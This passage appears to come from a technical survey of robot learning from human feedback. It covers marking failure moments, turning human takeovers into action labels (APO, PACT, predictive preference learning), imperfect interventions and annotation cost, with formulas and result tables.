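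In a study with 40 people, each person judged 20 pairs of videos of a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Half of the participants could also give reasons for their choices, and did so 61 percent of the time. The reward leveled off just above 0.8 with reasons and around 0.6 without them.

GPT-4 matched a human reader on 86 percent of the features and 77 percent of the judgments of approval. About 12 percent of the features it reported were not in the text. Mistakes about approval matter most because they raise the reward for behavior the person criticized.

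### Marking the moment directly

People can also mark the video themselves. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), annotators mark an interval, usually 10 to 40 frames long, from the earliest frame where the failure may have begun to the point where it has certainly happened. *HELP* (2026) uses single frames where progress stalls, reverses or resumes.

The start of a mistake is hard to place, so *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) has people mark the moment when the robot begins to correct itself. Three annotators placed this moment consistently, but the times before and after it were less reliable.

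The earlier formula for weighted steps gives a rough estimate of how much marking steps helps. Suppose one wrist angle decides every comparison of two 64-step recordings of a 7-joint arm, and CPL counts only 10 marked steps in each recording. If the marks always include the decisive step, the useful part of the update equals the random part after about 110 comparisons, compared with 700 without marks. If they include it 80 percent of the time, it takes about 170. Below 40 percent, it takes more comparisons than using no marks.

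### How action preference optimization labels a takeover

In a takeover, a person watching the robot takes the controls when it gets into trouble. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (Xia et al., NeurIPS 2025) turns these interventions into labels for single actions. Its method, action preference optimization (APO), labels the robot's last ten actions before the takeover as undesirable and all other actions, including the person's, as desirable.

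DPO would need a good and a bad action from the same state. On a real robot, such pairs are hard to collect because the robot can't undo what it has done. If it pushes a block aside and the person then takes over, the correction starts with the block in a different place. APO avoids the need for pairs with a loss adapted from Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate labels of good and bad:

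r = log(π/π_ref)

v = λ_D σ(r − z) for a desirable action

v = λ_U σ(z − r) for an undesirable action

Training maximizes the average of v. The number z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, so the probability of a desirable action must rise by more than the policy's general drift. Each action has its own term, which isn't summed with the terms of other actions in the segment.

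The weights λ_D and λ_U depend on how far the predicted movement is from the recorded one, which token probabilities don't show. Dividing this error by the total error in the training batch gives w, and the weights are

λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D w)

λ_U = exp(−β_U w)

When both β values are 5, a desirable action that accounts for 40 percent of the batch's error has a weight of 0.86, and an undesirable one has a weight of 0.14. At 5 percent of the error, the weights are 0.22 and 0.78, respectively. Training therefore concentrates on corrections the policy has not yet learned and bad actions it would still repeat.

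These weights don't identify which of the ten blamed actions was the mistake. The policy chose all ten itself, so its predictions should start close to all of them and give them similar weights. The method also doesn't penalize gripper tokens, because the gripper's setting is often the same before and after a takeover. As a result, a command that closes the gripper too early isn't penalized.

The mistake can also fall outside the ten-action window. The real robot in these experiments ran at 20 actions per second, so ten actions last half a second. If a bad grasp becomes visible only after 1.5 seconds, the faulty gripper closing lies at least 30 actions before the takeover and counts as desirable. The reweighting limits the effect of this mislabeling, since λ_D is close to zero for an action the policy already predicts.

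### Results for action preference optimization

Xia and colleagues started from OpenVLA and collected 50 trajectories with takeovers for each of four simulated tasks. They collected another 20 for each test with a changed position, background or texture, and 20 for a real task in which the robot fits a square piece onto a stick. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Method | Simulation | Simulation, changed scenes | Real robot | Real robot, changed scenes |
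|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5 | 21.3 | 65 | 20 |
| Imitating all the data | 39.0 | 22.7 | 65 | 15 |
| DPO with artificial bad actions | 37.0 | 14.0 | – | – |
| Whole-trajectory preferences | 41.5 | 19.3 | 75 | 35 |
| KTO, without reweighting | 44.5 | 24.0 | – | – |
| APO | 48.0 | 28.0 | 85 | 47 |

(For KTO in the first column, the paper prints 43.5, but its four task rates average 44.5.)

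APO did best in every column. The DPO baseline used the policy's own predictions with random noise added as its bad actions. It did worse than no further training, so real mistakes were evidently more useful than artificial ones.

The gain from reweighting is less certain. In the first column it comes almost entirely from a coffee-making task, where success rose from 48 to 60 percent. With 50 trials, a difference that size could be due to chance. The real-robot rates come from only 20 attempts per setting.

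### PACT looks for where the trouble began

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, search for the poor segment instead of blaming a fixed number of actions. Their method, PACT, builds on HIL-SERL and is not a direct method. HIL-SERL trains a robot by online reinforcement learning while a person intervenes. If the robot drifts off course and the person rescues the task, the drifting actions also receive credit for the success.

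PACT first trains a progress model on 20 demonstrations. From camera images and the arm's position, the model predicts what share of the task is complete. When a person takes over, PACT looks back for a point where predicted progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. The poor segment starts there and ends when predicted progress has risen for three steps in a row, or just before the takeover.

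At the takeover, PACT also records what the policy would have done in that state, without executing it. This yields a matched pair of actions on a real robot, though nobody sees what the robot's action would have led to. PACT assumes that the human action is better and measures how far the learned values disagree:

C = max(Q(s, a_robot) − Q(s, a_human), 0)

It then lowers the training targets for Q in the poor segment by C times a weight that rises from 0.05 at the start of the segment to 1 at the end. If the values are 0.6 for the robot's action and 0.4 for the human's, C is 0.2, so the target falls by 0.01 for the first action and 0.2 for the last. Liu and colleagues reason that early actions may have been harmless exploration. But if a slip at the start of the segment caused the later problems, this weighting penalizes the slip least.

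A second loss pulls the policy toward the human action and pushes it away from the robot's:

‖μ − a_human‖² + 1 / (‖μ − a_robot‖² + ε)

Here μ is the policy's average action and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. By itself, this loss overshoots small corrections. If the robot's and the person's actions are 0.1 apart and ε is tiny, the loss is lowest when μ is about 1.0 from the robot's action, ten times the size of the person's correction. In PACT, the reinforcement learning loss presumably limits this overshoot.

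The researchers compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks using a real robot arm. The intervention rate is the share of steps in which a person controlled the arm.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Intervention rate, HIL-SERL | Intervention rate, PACT | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% | 23.2 | 21.4 |
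| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% | 51.8 | 30.3 |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% | 75.0 | 46.6 |
| Pick and place | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% | 110.8 | 94.5 |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% | 142.6 | 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% | 80.7 | 63.0 |

On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90 percent with the full method, 80 percent without the second loss, and 60 percent without the correction of the poor segments. This suggests that treating those segments differently helps, but a fixed window before each takeover, which Liu and colleagues didn't test, might have worked as well.

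The correction also went too far. Compared with the returns the robot actually collected, HIL-SERL overestimated the value of actions in poor segments by 0.02 to 0.11, whereas PACT underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's error was larger on four of the five tasks, but it may still help the policy because underestimating these actions is safer than overestimating them.

### One takeover copied to future states

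In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) try to have the person act before the robot makes a mistake. Their system predicts where the robot will be over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over.

The system then copies the correction to the first L predicted states. In each, it assumes the person would still prefer their own action to the robot's, and it trains on that preference with DPO's loss, without the reference policy. A second loss term trains the policy to imitate the person's actions in the states where they took control. Each comparison covers only one action in one state, so a longer horizon L copies one preference to more states rather than spreading it over more actions, as a longer segment would.

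Suppose a robot's hand is drifting to the left of a drawer handle and the person moves it right. The same correction would probably help over the next few steps of drift. If the correction was to close the gripper, it would soon be wrong, because the handle would no longer be between the fingers. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound on how far the policy falls short of the person:

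shortfall = O( √(e + δ_label) + δ_state )

The number e is the error left after training. δ_state measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from those the robot visits, and it shrinks as L grows. δ_label measures how often the copied labels are wrong, and it grows with L. SP3O's bound has a similar tradeoff, except that longer segments reduce the judge's error.

In a driving simulator, the best horizon was four steps, or 0.4 seconds. The horizon was also set to four steps for wiping a table and to six for fitting a metal ring over a peg. With real people supervising, the driving policy succeeded 76 percent of the time after 10,000 steps, of which people controlled 29 percent. The best earlier method succeeded 46 percent of the time, with people controlling 49 percent of the steps. The whole session took 12 minutes.

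In tests where a trained policy replaced the person, the method relied heavily on the contrast between the two actions. The full method succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when the robot only imitated the copied human actions and 42 percent without the copied comparisons.

All of these experiments were simulated, and the arm tasks used the simulator itself to predict the future. A real arm would need a model of contact, which is harder to predict than the path of a car. With noisy predictions, the method kept its lead on driving and wiping at twice the noise level it tolerated on the ring task.

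### Late takeovers and imperfect corrections

Without a predicted path on the screen, people tend to intervene late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) assumes that a person steps in once the robot's errors over a recent window add up to more than the person will tolerate. A single serious error triggers a takeover at once, but small errors can accumulate before the person steps in. Assigning blame to a fixed window of actions before the takeover therefore suits sudden failures better than gradual ones.

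The absence of a takeover is also only weak evidence that the robot is doing well. *MILE* (2025) assumes that people intervene only if their own action would be much better than the one they expect from the robot. They may misjudge the robot's next action or let a small fault pass. APO nevertheless counts every action outside its ten-action window as desirable.

When a person intervenes can be informative. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that features of the robot's motion help predict when people will step in, although many of the corrections in its data came very late. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions significantly affects how well training converges. Its operators follow a fixed procedure in which they first complete three to five episodes themselves, then let the robot explore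 after severe errors, and give another full demonstration after five failures in a row.

When people take over from a robot, their actions are often no better than the robot's. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over when progress stalled, but their actions had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections.

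In the earlier Gaussian example with correct labels, comparing two single actions of a 7-joint arm in the same state takes about 11 comparisons for the useful part of the update to equal the random part. Comparing 64-step segments takes 700. If only 69.9 percent of the single-action labels are right and the errors are random, the 11 rises to about 70. At 51.8 percent, it rises to about 8,500, far more than the 700 for correctly labeled segments. Real errors are probably less harmful, because people should make most of them when the two actions are almost equally good.

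*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows for imperfect corrections by accepting any action within a ball around the human's action, with a radius proportional to the distance between the human's action and the robot's. If the robot moved 2 centimeters, the person moved 6 in the same direction, and the ratio is 0.5, any movement from 4 to 8 centimeters in that direction is acceptable. A larger correction therefore leaves a wider range, which makes sense if people overshoot when they rescue a robot from serious trouble. Further corrections in similar states narrow the range.

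### What the extra attention buys

People can judge recordings whenever they have time, but a takeover requires someone to watch the robot live. In the PACT experiments, training took 63 minutes per task on average. Multiplying each task's training time by its intervention rate suggests that the person steered for about 24 minutes, compared with about 40 minutes under HIL-SERL. The person still had to watch the robot for the rest of the training.

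Few experiments compare different forms of feedback for the same amount of human time. Torne and colleagues come closest. For three of their four real tasks, they collected about as many overall verdicts as labels on named aspects, or more. On the fourth, folding shorts, matching the number was impractical, but they still spent more time on the overall verdicts. Labels on named aspects still worked better, so their advantage doesn't come just from extra labeling time.

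The earlier figures suggest that marking the decisive moment saves time if each mark takes less than roughly a minute. At about 19 seconds per pair of 6.4-second clips, the 700 unmarked comparisons in the wrist example would take about 3.7 hours, while 170 marked comparisons are enough if the marks include the decisive step 80 percent of the time. This estimate applies only when one moment decides the verdict. If the person dislikes jerky movement throughout the recording, there is no single moment to mark, and ignoring the other steps would discard useful evidence.
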